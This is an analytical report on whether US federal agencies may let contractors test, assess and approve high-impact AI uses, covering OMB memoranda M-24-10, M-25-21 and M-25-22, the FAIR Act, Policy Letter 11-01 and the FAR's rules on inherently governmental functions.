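# Can US Agencies Let Contractors Decide Whether an AI Use Is Safe and Respects Rights?

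## The decisions an agency must make before it uses AI on the public

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence to help doctors review medical exams, identify people from photographs, sift tips for investigators and process benefits. Before an agency uses such a system, someone has to decide that it is safe enough and respects the rights of the people it affects. Private companies build much of the technology and can do much of the analysis behind that decision. But federal policy bars agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental" functions, which are so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them.

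For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is developing a model to predict whether a veteran is likely to attempt suicide (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If the model misses a veteran at risk, that person could die, and if it flags too many people, staff could have more cases than they can handle. Suppose one company builds the model, another tests it and writes up the risks, and a VA official signs the write-up. It is not obvious whether the VA or the companies judged the model acceptable.

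An agency that uses a contractor's AI may delegate either of two kinds of decisions. It may let the model decide individual cases, such as which veteran gets a call, or it may let a contractor judge whether the model is fit to use on veterans at all. Even if VA clinicians treat the model's output as advice and make every decision about patients themselves, they may still have taken a contractor's word that the advice is sound. This report is about the contractor's judgment. How much the model decides matters mainly because it determines which rules apply.

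### Who must act at each step

Those rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum of April 3, 2025, usually cited as M-25-21. Most of it is about speeding up adoption, but OMB also set seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI and gave agencies a year to document that they follow them. Each agency must also have a Chief AI Officer, who promotes AI and oversees the management of its risks.

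The decisions an agency must make depend on whether the AI use is high-impact. Under OMB's definition, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of several interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, housing, credit or government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. The Chief AI Officer must establish a process for classifying uses and recording the classifications, but OMB does not specify who classifies each use. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person checks the output. AI used in a sensitive process is not high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

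OMB lists fifteen kinds of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact, including patient risk assessment (which seems to cover the VA's suicide model), biometric identification by law enforcement, eligibility for benefits, and federal hiring. To rebut the presumption, "an appropriate agency official" must document in writing why the use falls outside the definition and notify the Chief AI Officer, who can reverse the finding at any time. A contractor therefore cannot make this determination, although nothing in M-25-21 prohibits a contractor from drafting the document. The presumption is also weaker than it looks, because it applies only where the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision, which is usually the point in dispute.

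Once a use counts as high-impact, the agency must test it before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks. OMB gives this duty to "agencies" without naming an official, and it expects that some agencies will have no access to a vendor's source code, model or data. Such an agency can still test by querying the system and watching the outputs, or by sending evaluation data to the vendor, which runs the test on its own product and returns the results. In the second case, an agency that picks the test data keeps some control, but it has to trust the vendor's account of what happened. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to test in real-world conditions and to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data.

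The agency must then complete an AI impact assessment, the written record on which the final decision rests. It has seven parts:

- the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit
- the quality of the data and the model's capability
- the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigations
- a schedule for reassessment
- costs
- the results of an independent review
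- a signed acceptance of the risk

OMB does not specify who writes any of this, so M-25-21 alone would allow a contractor to draft everything except the review and the signature. This is a large gap because whoever drafts the assessment chooses which harms to look for and what to compare the AI against, and later readers mostly see what the drafter thought worth including.

OMB is more definite about the review. The reviewer must be "within the agency" and must not have been involved in the AI's development. The reviewer must identify concerns or gaps in the assessment, and any comments must go into the file and to the person accepting the risk. "Within the agency" most naturally means a federal employee. Because OMB wrote "agency official" elsewhere but not here, an agency might argue that an on-site contractor qualifies, though that argument would be weak. The more practical weakness is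 that the reviewer need not repeat any tests or examine the system, and the person accepting the risk need not answer the comments.

The signature must come from "the individual accepting the risk". That individual is almost certainly an agency official, because OMB also directs agencies to enable "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" to identify, assess, mitigate and accept risk, preferably officials who answer for the outcome of the mission. It is less clear who must do the work before the signature, because enabling officials to identify and assess risks does not forbid contractors from doing it for them. An official at the lowest appropriate level who is accountable for the mission may well be the program manager who wants the system running.

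OMB restricts waivers more tightly than any other step. The Chief AI Officer may waive a minimum practice for a specific AI application after finding in writing that following it would make people less safe or their rights less secure overall, or would unacceptably hinder critical operations. The finding must rest on a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, but even here OMB leaves open who prepares that assessment. The officer may not delegate the waiver power downward, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, and must recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), issued alongside the memorandum, describes the Chief AI Officers who hold this power as "change agents and AI advocates".

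After deployment, the agency must keep testing the AI and, where feasible, hold periodic human reviews to catch falling performance, security problems or violations of rights. It must also train the people who operate the AI, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. OMB names no official who must watch the system or order the shutdown. A vendor that hosts the system will often see a problem first, so the agency could come to rely on the vendor for both without deciding to.

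### What OMB changed from the 2024 rules

M-25-21 replaced OMB memorandum M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. M-24-10 had two categories where M-25-21 has one. "Safety-impacting" AI produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect things such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. "Rights-impacting" AI was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on a particular person's or entity's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. M-25-21 kept many of the minimum practices but changed how responsibility is assigned.

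| Step | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting the presumption | Only the Chief AI Officer, after a documented risk assessment, with a report to OMB within 30 days | An appropriate agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| Independent review | The Chief AI Officer, an AI oversight board or another suitable agency office checks that the system works and that benefits outweigh risks | A reviewer within the agency identifies concerns or gaps |
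| Going ahead | Agencies should not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | An individual signs to accept the risk |
| Waivers | Only the Chief AI Officer | Only the Chief AI Officer |

M-24-10 (2024) required evaluators to reach a conclusion about the system based on the impact assessment and the results of real-world testing. M-25-21 (2025) requires the reviewer only to comment, but it also requires one person to sign the decision. M-24-10 did not list a signature among the required contents of an assessment. A signature makes it easier to find out who is responsible, but it does less to ensure that the person understood what they signed.

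In 2025, OMB removed the broader trigger for the presumption. Under the 2024 rules, an agency had to start from the presumption whenever AI significantly influenced a listed decision, and only the Chief AI Officer could then take the use out. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank, contrasts a 2024 test of whether AI would "control or significantly influence" outcomes with a 2025 test of whether it is the principal basis for them. That contrast is accurate for the lists of presumed uses, but both of the 2024 definitions already included "principal basis".

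Neither memorandum limits how much of the work contractors may do, and OMB considered and rejected such a limit in 2024. Some commenters on the draft of M-24-10 feared a large increase in outsourcing and asked for a presumption that government employees would design, develop, test and operate AI whenever feasible. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that a broad resourcing requirement would be "impractical and intrusive" given how much agencies' uses vary. It instead encouraged agencies to train existing staff. Because the proposal grouped testing with building and running systems, OMB didn't have to say whether testing or risk assessment alone deserved a stricter rule.

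### Uses outside the rules

Some of the most consequential government AI never goes through this sequence. OMB excludes AI that is part of a national security system and leaves it to other policy. That policy is moving toward faster adoption. A June 2026 presidential memo calls for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). OMB encourages intelligence agencies to follow the minimum practices for their other systems but does not require it. When commenters warned in 2023 that agencies could use the national security exclusion to shield law enforcement and immigration systems, OMB replied that its legal authority did not extend further and that federal law limits which systems qualify.

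Pilot programs are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer certifies them, and the agency lets people opt in and out when possible and applies the minimum practices where practicable. The requirements also don't cover basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop a particular application for an agency.

A footnote also excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including laboratories engaged in national defense research and production, because the statute from which OMB takes its definition of "agency" leaves them out. Several of the Department of Energy's national laboratories are such facilities. M-25-21 still covers AI that someone develops or uses "on behalf of" a covered agency, so a laboratory's work for the department may come under it. But given the footnote, it is hard to see how a reviewer employed by the laboratory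 could count as "within the agency".

### What agencies have done since

OMB does not appear to have amended its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, and agencies still treat it as the governing policy. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added contract requirements for large language models. The more important changes in 2026 came from agencies interpreting M-25-21.

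In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that several uses of AI in hiring, including helping to evaluate applicants, generally are not high-impact, even though employment decisions are on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Alder (2026) gave the reasoning in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI-assisted product, that review justifies the decision, and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool can summarize and recommend candidates, weigh heavily on who gets the job, and still not be subject to the safeguards. The objection seems right, because OPM's argument holds only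 where officials really do this review, and once an agency has classified the tool as not high-impact, OMB's memorandum no longer requires anyone to monitor whether they do.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further on waivers. Its revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on certain uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quoted critics who pointed out that such a waiver needs no independent review, public notice or end date. Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when the officer waives one of the seven minimum practices, but they don't cover waivers of the prohibitions that DHS wrote for itself.

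Agencies have complied unevenly with the practices themselves. The deadline was April 3, 2026, and the trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The VA had one of the more complete records in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retirement. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy relabeled some uses as not high-impact, which exempted those uses from the requirements. DHS and the departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no updates. The Energy Department also reported one of the few waivers, of independent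 review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contractors operate. It had classed that tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need the waiver.

In the inventories that agencies must publish each year, Brookings counted more than 3,600 AI uses across 41 agencies for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. More than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk. Agencies may have done the work without reporting it, and some were still updating their entries at the time, but outsiders cannot check. Brookings also matched entries across years and found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies said that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. According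 to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that they are.

Brookings found that contractors, alone or with agency staff, developed about 63 percent of the roughly 1,600 AI uses for which agencies disclosed the developer. Contractors had a role in developing 72 percent of fully deployed systems, and agencies built the rest entirely in-house. Among projects not yet deployed, the split was about even. Agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, or they may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to put them into service. The data don't show which explanation is right. *AI in Action*, the CIO Council's summary of the 2024 inventories, put the in-house share at about half of all reported uses. Comparing the 2024 and 2025 figures is risky because most 2025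 entries don't identify the developer.

These figures describe who built the systems. There are no figures on who judged them, because the reporting form doesn't collect that information. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) instructs agencies to report whether they bought a system from a vendor, had it developed under contract or built it in-house. For deployed high-impact uses, agencies must also report whether testing, an impact assessment and an independent review have taken place. No field covers who ran the tests, wrote the assessment or signed it. The VA's public entry for its suicide model would read the same whether contractors or its own staff did all the testing and assessment.

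## What makes a function inherently governmental

Whether an agency may leave testing and assessment to a contractor depends first on whether the work is inherently governmental. Congress defined that term in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998, which it wrote to identify government work that companies might do instead. The Act requires agencies to list each year the activities they perform that are not inherently governmental, and to use a competitive process to decide whether employees or companies should do them. Agencies now use the same definition to decide which judgments they must make themselves.

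### The statutory definition

Under the Act, a function is inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. On its own this is nearly circular, because it reserves to employees the work that employees have to do. Congress gave it more content by including functions that require discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgments in making decisions for the government. The Act also describes such work as interpreting and executing federal law so as to have any of five effects:

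- to bind the United States to act or not to act, whether by contract, policy, regulation, authorization or order
- to determine, protect and advance its economic, political, territorial, property or other interests, for example by military or diplomatic action, court proceedings or contract management
- to significantly affect the life, liberty or property of private persons
- to appoint, direct or control federal officers or employees
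- to exert ultimate control over federal property, including the collection and spending of federal funds

The part of the Act's definition about effects on life, liberty or property comes closest to OMB's definition of high-impact AI. But OMB's definition depends on what an AI system's output is used for, while the Act's depends on what a person does when carrying out the law.

The Act also says that the term "does not normally include" two kinds of work. The first is internal and mainly ministerial work, such as building security, mail and cafeterias. The second is gathering information for officials and giving them advice, opinions, recommendations or ideas, which covers much of what an expert contractor does. The word "normally" allows that some advice may be so decisive that giving it amounts to governing, but the Act provides no way to recognize it.

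### From competitions to Policy Letter 11-01

For years the definition mattered mostly because of OMB Circular A-76, the policy on competitions between federal employees and companies, first issued in 1966 and last updated in 2003. Under the circular, commercial work was to be opened to competition, while inherently governmental work was exempt. As the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies* (2026) describes the process, an agency announced a competition, wrote a statement of the work it needed, worked out the most efficient way for its own staff to do the job, and compared the cost with companies' offers. A standard competition could take 12 months and a streamlined one 90 days.

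Congress has blocked these competitions through spending laws since fiscal year 2009. The Defense Department's supplementary guidance for contracting officers, DFARS PGI's *PGI 207.3* (2026), describes the restrictions as a ban on contracting out any work that civilian employees now perform or that the department has designated for them. The moratorium therefore protects many federal jobs that are not inherently governmental. It offers much less protection to new kinds of work, such as testing AI, that an agency gives to contractors from the start.

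The definition has recently become more important at the Defense Department. In an April 2025 memo, the Deputy Secretary of Defense wrote that all functions that are not inherently governmental "should be prioritized for privatization", according to the Congressional Research Service. That makes falling outside the definition a reason to contract work out, whereas under the FAIR Act it only makes the work eligible for a contract.

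The most detailed account of the definition came out of the opposite worry, that agencies were outsourcing too much. In 2008 Congress directed OMB to write a single definition for all agencies and to set criteria for "critical" work. In a March 2009 memorandum, President Obama warned that the line between governmental and commercial work had blurred and that contractors might be performing inherently governmental work, and he ordered OMB to clarify when outsourcing is appropriate. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which is part of OMB, then issued *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), which adopted the FAIR Act definition unchanged and added tests, lists and management duties. The office had mistakenly addressed the letter only to civilian agencies. A correction notice, the Federal Register's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance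 of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2012), clarified that it also applies to defense agencies.

### The two tests

Under the letter, an agency first checks the Act, other statutes and a list of 24 examples in the letter's first appendix. If any of these makes a function inherently governmental, the agency must not consider contracting it out. The agency applies two tests to other functions, case by case, and a function that meets either is inherently governmental.

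One test is the nature of the function. A function that involves exercising the sovereign powers of the United States is inherently governmental, regardless of the type or level of discretion. The letter's examples are officially representing the country in an intergovernmental body, arresting a person, and sentencing a convicted person to prison. A contractor may not take the place of a marshal who arrests someone on a judge's warrant, even if the marshal has almost nothing to decide.

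This test is hard to extend beyond its examples. Holding a prisoner seems as much an exercise of sovereign power as arresting one, yet the letter lists prisoner detention and transport as work that contractors may generally do. When the Office of Federal Procurement Policy published its draft in 2010, some commenters asked it to explain "sovereign", and others thought examples would work better than any definition. The office made only minimal changes and conceded that the value of the test "may be limited".

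The other test concerns discretion, and it does most of the work in hard cases. A function is inherently governmental if all of the following are true:

1. Exercising the discretion commits the government to a course of action.
2. At least two alternative courses of action exist.
3. Existing policies, procedures, orders or other guidance do not already limit the decision in two ways: by identifying a range of acceptable decisions or conduct on the overall policy or direction of the action, and by subjecting the decisions to "meaningful oversight" and, whenever necessary, an agency official's final approval.

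Both limits must be in place before a contractor may exercise discretion that commits the government. A contractor with precise instructions but no supervision would still be performing an inherently governmental function, as would a closely supervised contractor who had not been told what range of decisions was acceptable.

The list of inherently governmental functions includes, for example, deciding what surplus property to sell and on what terms. But an agency may authorize a contractor to sell property at prices within a specified range, subject to other reasonable conditions. The contractor chooses the prices and each sale binds the government, but officials have already decided what can be sold and on what terms.

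Security in a dangerous place shows how the limits can fail. The FAIR Act cites building security as an example of work that is not normally inherently governmental. Guards in a volatile, high-risk environment may have the same duties as guards at a quiet office in Washington, but the responsible official may be unable to anticipate what they will face, and so unable to specify in advance what they may do. The letter therefore treats such security as potentially inherently governmental.

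Whether a function is inherently governmental can depend on the agency as well as the task. If two agencies hire contractors to make the same kind of binding decision, but only one has clear rules and people who can check the decisions, the other has contracted out an inherently governmental function. This makes the test demanding but also hard to enforce, because nobody can apply it by reading the contract alone.

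Within that limit, the letter lets contractors develop options or carry out a course of action, as long as they have no authority to decide on the overall course and an official can override them. They may recommend actions, emphasize certain conclusions, choose their techniques, decide whom to consult and, unless the contract specifies otherwise, decide "how frequently to test".

Even a contractor with no formal power to decide anything may not do the work if its involvement would be so extensive, or its product so close to the agency's final product, that it would "effectively preempt" the officials' decision. To avoid this, an agency must have enough trained employees throughout the contract to evaluate the contractor's work independently. It should also consider whether time pressure or other conditions would limit officials' power to reject the work. If they would, using federal employees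 may be the only way to keep control, according to the letter.

Agencies cannot always keep control of contracted work by supervising it more closely. They generally need specific legal authority for "personal services" contracts, under which officials supervise a contractor's staff much as they would their own employees. If keeping control would require this kind of supervision and the agency lacks authority for it, the agency should not contract out the function.

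### Three categories of work

The letter also covers two categories of work that contractors may do under certain conditions. "Closely associated" functions support inherently governmental ones, and "critical" functions are those an agency needs to carry out and keep control of its mission.

| Category | Danger | Who may do the work | The agency's main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently governmental | People who are not accountable as officials make the government's decisions | Federal employees only | Keep contractors out, and correct the situation promptly if they are already doing the work |
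| Closely associated | A contractor's work interferes with officials' own decisions | Employees or contractors | Give special consideration to using employees, and manage any contractor closely |
| Critical | The agency loses control of its mission and operations | Employees or contractors, if the agency has enough internal capability | Keep enough skilled employees to direct the work and keep it going if a contractor defaults |

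The government reserves some work for its own employees to preserve accountability. Under the letter's policy, government action should result from "informed, independent judgments made by government officials", who answer ultimately to the President and must obey the laws on federal employees' conduct. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy pointed out that contractors may have motives besides the public interest, and that the controls agencies use on their own employees may not work on contractors.

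The list of closely associated functions includes policy analysis, drafting regulations under specific direction, technical evaluation of bids, inspection services and legal advice. An agency that uses contractors for such work must follow a checklist that requires it to set ranges of acceptable decisions in the contract, establish an oversight process in advance, and assign enough employees with the expertise "to administer or perform the work". It must also identify contractors and their products where outsiders might mistake them for government employees or products, and avoid or reduce conflicts of interest. The staffing requirement is the hardest to meet, because agencies often hire contractors for work that few of their own employees know how to do.

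There is no list of critical functions, because what is critical depends on the agency. The letter's examples include mediation at the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, an agency that exists to mediate. Alternative dispute resolution, which includes mediation, is also on the list of closely associated functions. An agency that hires an outside mediator for an occasional staff dispute has to guard against the mediator encroaching on officials' decisions, but it would hardly lose control of its mission if the mediator quit. Work can also fall into both categories, and then both sets of duties apply.

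To have enough internal capability, an agency needs employees who understand its requirements, can formulate alternatives and can manage the product. It must also be able to continue critical operations, with its own staff or another contractor, if the first contractor defaults. The letter sets no number or ratio. Officials must decide case by case, considering the complexity of the work and the expertise they already have.

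The remedies also differ. If a contractor is performing inherently governmental work, an agency may be able to regain control by assigning more expert overseers. Otherwise it must bring the work in-house on an accelerated schedule, timed if possible so that it can let the contract option lapse or end that part of the contract. If an agency relies too heavily on contractors for a critical function, it should hire or train employees. Once it has enough capability to keep control, it should decide who does the remaining work based on cost.

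### Why the letter divides functions into activities

The letter encourages agencies to classify each activity separately, because a function such as hiring or awarding a contract involves many tasks. Treating all of contract awarding as inherently governmental would mean that only government employees could file the paperwork, while opening all of it to contractors would let a company choose the winner.

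In an example from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, determining that a price is reasonable and awarding the contract are inherently governmental functions. Preparing the technical evaluation and drafting the price negotiation memorandum are closely associated with such functions, provided that officials have the time and knowledge to evaluate other recommendations themselves. Filing the contract documents is neither. In hiring, officials must conduct the interviews and select the employee, but a contractor may screen résumés under agency guidelines.

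The weakness of this approach is that an agency can split a judgment into research, analysis, drafting and approval, and give contractors everything except the approval. Each task might be allowed on its own even though the approving official had little left to decide. The rule against preempting officials is the main protection, because it applies to the contractor's involvement as a whole. Before awarding a contract, an agency must also confirm that the contractor's role is limited enough for senior managers to develop options and take a different course.

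The lists sometimes reserve preparatory work as well as approval for federal employees. Interviewing job applicants is inherently governmental even though it is partly information gathering. Drafting congressional testimony, replies to congressional correspondence and responses to audit reports is also inherently governmental, although contractors may draft policy documents and proposed regulations. The office did not explain the difference. A plausible reason is that Congress and auditors need the agency's own account of what it did, and a contractor's draft could shape that account too much. OMB could likewise reserve the drafting of other documents, including AI impact assessments.

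### The dispute over the 2011 letter

The draft letter drew more than 30,350 responses. About 30,000 people sent the same form letter, complaining of excessive outsourcing and asking OMB to extend the definition to all critical and closely associated functions. They also wanted to reserve all security and intelligence work, interrogation, military and police training, and weapons maintenance. About 240 respondents sent another form letter, warning that the policy would discourage managers from using the private sector. The roughly 110 respondents who did not use a form letter generally supported clarifying the rules but disagreed about whether the policy reserved too much work or too little.

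The Office of Federal Procurement Policy refused to widen the definition. It argued that agencies could control closely associated work without doing all of it themselves, and that a ban on contracting it out would deprive them of useful expertise. Its main example was federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), private organizations that agencies sponsor to meet long-term research needs. FFRDCs have unusual access to government data and must be objective and free of organizational conflicts of interest, but even they may not perform inherently governmental functions.

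The wider definition also posed a legal problem. Much of the closely associated list is analysis and advice, which the FAIR Act normally excludes from the term "inherently governmental function." OMB would have had trouble reserving the whole list for federal employees without action by Congress.

The office made concessions to both sides. It expanded its list of inherently governmental functions to include combat, some security work connected with combat, determining that prices are reasonable, making final determinations about contractors' performance, and selecting grant recipients. It also changed the draft's title, "Work Reserved for Performance by Federal Government Employees", and stated that reliance on contractors "is not, by itself, a cause for concern".

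A few respondents proposed a different test, called the "principal-agent" test. The name refers to situations where one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose conduct it cannot fully observe or control. Under this test, a function would be inherently governmental if having outsiders perform it could create serious risks because the government would have difficulty ensuring enough control.

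The office rejected the test because it doubted that the test would identify significantly different functions and feared confusion about what contractors may do. The first reason is somewhat persuasive, since the office's discretion test already included similar reasoning. For example, security in a volatile environment may be inherently governmental because the government cannot control the guards well enough. The warnings about time pressure and scarce expertise reflect the same concern about control.

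But the office gave no examples to support its prediction, and the two approaches can lead to different results. When the risk of losing control is high, the letter usually requires better oversight, while the principal-agent test would take the work away from contractors. For example, a mechanic who maintains weapons exercises no sovereign power and commits the government to no policy, so the work would usually meet neither of the letter's tests. If a bad repair could kill people and nobody in the agency could detect it in time, the principal-agent test would favor using a federal mechanic. In that case, the letter would probably treat the work as a critical function, which the agency could still contract out if it kept enough expertise to manage the contractor.

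A better argument against the test, which the office did not make, is that it would require agencies to do in-house the work for which they have the fewest qualified people, because agencies have the most trouble controlling contractors when they lack expertise. The test also sets no threshold for a "serious" risk or "sufficient" control, and Congress had asked for a definition that agencies could apply consistently. It was therefore reasonable to reject the test as a ban. But protection against loss of control now depends on whether agencies are willing to hire and keep capable overseers, and whether they are honest about having them.

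### The written determination under the FAR

Contracting officers work mainly from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for contracting. Section 7.503 of the codified *Part 7* prohibits agencies from using contracts for inherently governmental functions. It gives 20 examples of such functions and 19 examples of work that is generally not inherently governmental but may come close. OMB officials may review and change an agency's classification.

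The section also requires the agency head or a designated official to determine in writing that none of the functions are inherently governmental when a program office sends the contracting officer a statement of work. The assessment should emphasize how far "conditions and facts" restrict the discretion, decision-making responsibility or accountability of the officials who will use the contractor's work. The agency must resolve any disagreement before it invites bids. If it later modifies the statement of work, it needs another determination.

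The question is sensible, but officials have to answer it before the contractor starts work. Even if the statement of work limits the contractor to making recommendations, officials can't yet know whether anyone will have the time or knowledge to disagree with them. Policy Letter 11-01 partly addresses this problem by directing agencies to review contractors' work on an ongoing basis, with particular attention to closely associated and critical functions.

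These rules are in Subpart 7.5, which applies only to service contracts. A separate provision in Part 7 makes agency heads responsible for ensuring that no contract of any kind results in a contractor performing an inherently governmental function, but it does not require a written determination for each purchase.

The FAR also describes the limits less completely than the letter does. The office planned to have the FAR amended to match, but its list of inherently governmental functions still lacks combat, combat-related security, price reasonableness and the selection of grant recipients. The subpart contains neither of the letter's two tests and does not mention critical functions. The letter lists contractors only as nonvoting members of a board that evaluates bids, but the FAR's list of generally permissible work includes serving as voting members.

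### What the 2025 overhaul kept and changed

In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR to keep only provisions that are required by statute or otherwise necessary for sound procurement. The FAR Council, made up of the procurement policy office, the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, issued new text for each part before starting formal rulemaking. It released Part 7 on August 15, 2025, according to *FAR Council Issues Revisions to Parts 7, 24 and 44*, a summary by the law firm Schwabe. Agencies put such text into effect through "class deviations", which authorize their contracting officers to depart from the codified rule. The Defense Department's deviation took effect on February 1, 2026.

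The new Part 7, published as *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the ban, both lists, OMB's power of review and the written determination. Most of the changes to subpart 7.5 are matters of style, such as "must not" in place of "shall not", but a few could matter:

- **Regulations.** The old list gave "determining the content and application of regulations" as an example of determining agency policy. The new one mentions only "deciding the application of regulations". Read alone, this might suggest that a contractor could decide what a regulation contains. That reading is weak, because the list is not exhaustive, determining agency policy is still on it, and the policy letter reserves the content of regulations to officials.
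- **Support work.** The old text warned that support work may "approach" being inherently governmental because of its nature, the way the contractor performs it or the way the government manages it. The new text warns that the work may "cross the line" depending on the contractor's or government's approach. It no longer mentions the nature of the work, but it states more plainly that bad management can turn permissible support into a violation.
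- **Grouping.** The new list puts legal advice, inspection services and prisoner transport under "contract management support", where they plainly don't belong. This looks like a drafting error and should change little, since this list isn't exhaustive either.

The FAR Council removed more of the material on Circular A-76, leaving subpart 7.3 empty. That subpart had also required a clause giving displaced federal employees the right of first refusal for jobs with the contractor, whether or not the agency had held a competition. Removing the subpart's text does not repeal the circular or lift Congress's moratorium on competitions.

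Formal rulemaking began in June 2026 with FAR Case 2026-002 (FAR Council, *Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2026). The council proposed moving the policy on inherently governmental functions from subpart 7.5 to a new subpart 37.3, in the part on service contracts. It also proposed permanently deleting the A-76 coverage because Congress has kept competitions on hold since 2008. The council said its plain-language edits are not intended to change existing requirements and its revisions to Part 37 do not substantively change policy. Those statements should make it harder to argue that a dropped word gives contractors new authority.

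Comments were due by July 23, 2026, according to the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy. Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported that the overhaul was still under way on October 1, and no final rule on this part appears to have been issued since. The codified FAR still contains the old text, but contracting officers at agencies with deviations use the 2025 version.

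Policy Letter 11-01 also appears to remain in force. OMB does not seem to have rescinded it, and in January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described its definition as current. The letter directs agencies but creates no rights enforceable in court. If OMB withdrew it, the FAIR Act definition would survive, as would the FAR's ban, lists and requirement for a written determination. Agencies would lose the letter's more exact instructions on when a contractor's discretion goes too far, and its requirement to keep enough expertise to control critical work.

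## Which AI judgments the tests reserve to officials

No statute, regulation or White House memorandum appears to specify which parts of judging an AI system are inherently governmental, so one has to apply the tests in Policy Letter 11-01, from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), to each step. On the most natural reading of those tests, contractors may do most of the measuring and drafting, but officials must decide how much error is acceptable and whether the agency should use the system. This reading is not a ruling, and an agency's lawyers could reasonably dispute parts of it.

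### What OMB and agencies have said

OMB came closest to addressing the question in two memoranda on buying AI. In one of them, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18, 2024), OMB said that a vendor is sometimes "best equipped" to monitor a system's performance and its effects on rights and safety for the agency. The agency still had to oversee the vendor and get enough information to check compliance. Contracts also had to allow time and access for testing, including testing by others on the agency's behalf, so OMB expected outsiders to do some of this work.

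OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, replaced that memorandum. It lets vendors run tests if the agency monitors them closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". Agencies must define the data for independent evaluations, and the vendor should not have access to it. That restriction is hard to reconcile with M-25-21, which lets an agency without access to a model send evaluation data to the vendor. An agency that does so would need new data for its next test.

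None of the three memoranda mentions inherently governmental functions in its main text. However, OMB wrote that M-25-22 does not supersede more general acquisition policies. The FAR's ban and the policy letter therefore still apply to AI contracts.

Agencies repeat the ban without explaining what it covers. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs an agreement that any part of the department can use to hire AI specialists from small businesses. CDAO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Talent 2.0 Basic Ordering Agreement (BOA) Ordering Guide* (2025) prohibits inherently governmental functions and requires a worksheet on them for each order. It also allows "studies, analyses and evaluations" that support decisions, but doesn't specify when evaluating an AI system's risks stops being a study and becomes a decision. The guide also calls for contractors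 to integrate fully into the offices they support as a "seamless Government-Contractor team", which is hard to reconcile with the policy letter's instruction to keep contractors identifiable.

### The argument for reserving the judgment

The argument that only officials may judge an AI use acceptable has four premises:

1. The judgment weighs values, such as stopping improper payments against paying honest people on time.
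2. It commits the agency to one course of action when others were available.
3. It can significantly affect people's life, liberty or property.
4. Existing rules do not narrow the choice enough for a contractor to make it.

The first and third premises connect the judgment to the FAIR Act's definition. Refuting either one alone would not let contractors make the judgment, because the second and fourth together meet the letter's discretion test. The second premise matters most, because it is hard to describe someone as making the government's decisions if they don't commit it to anything.

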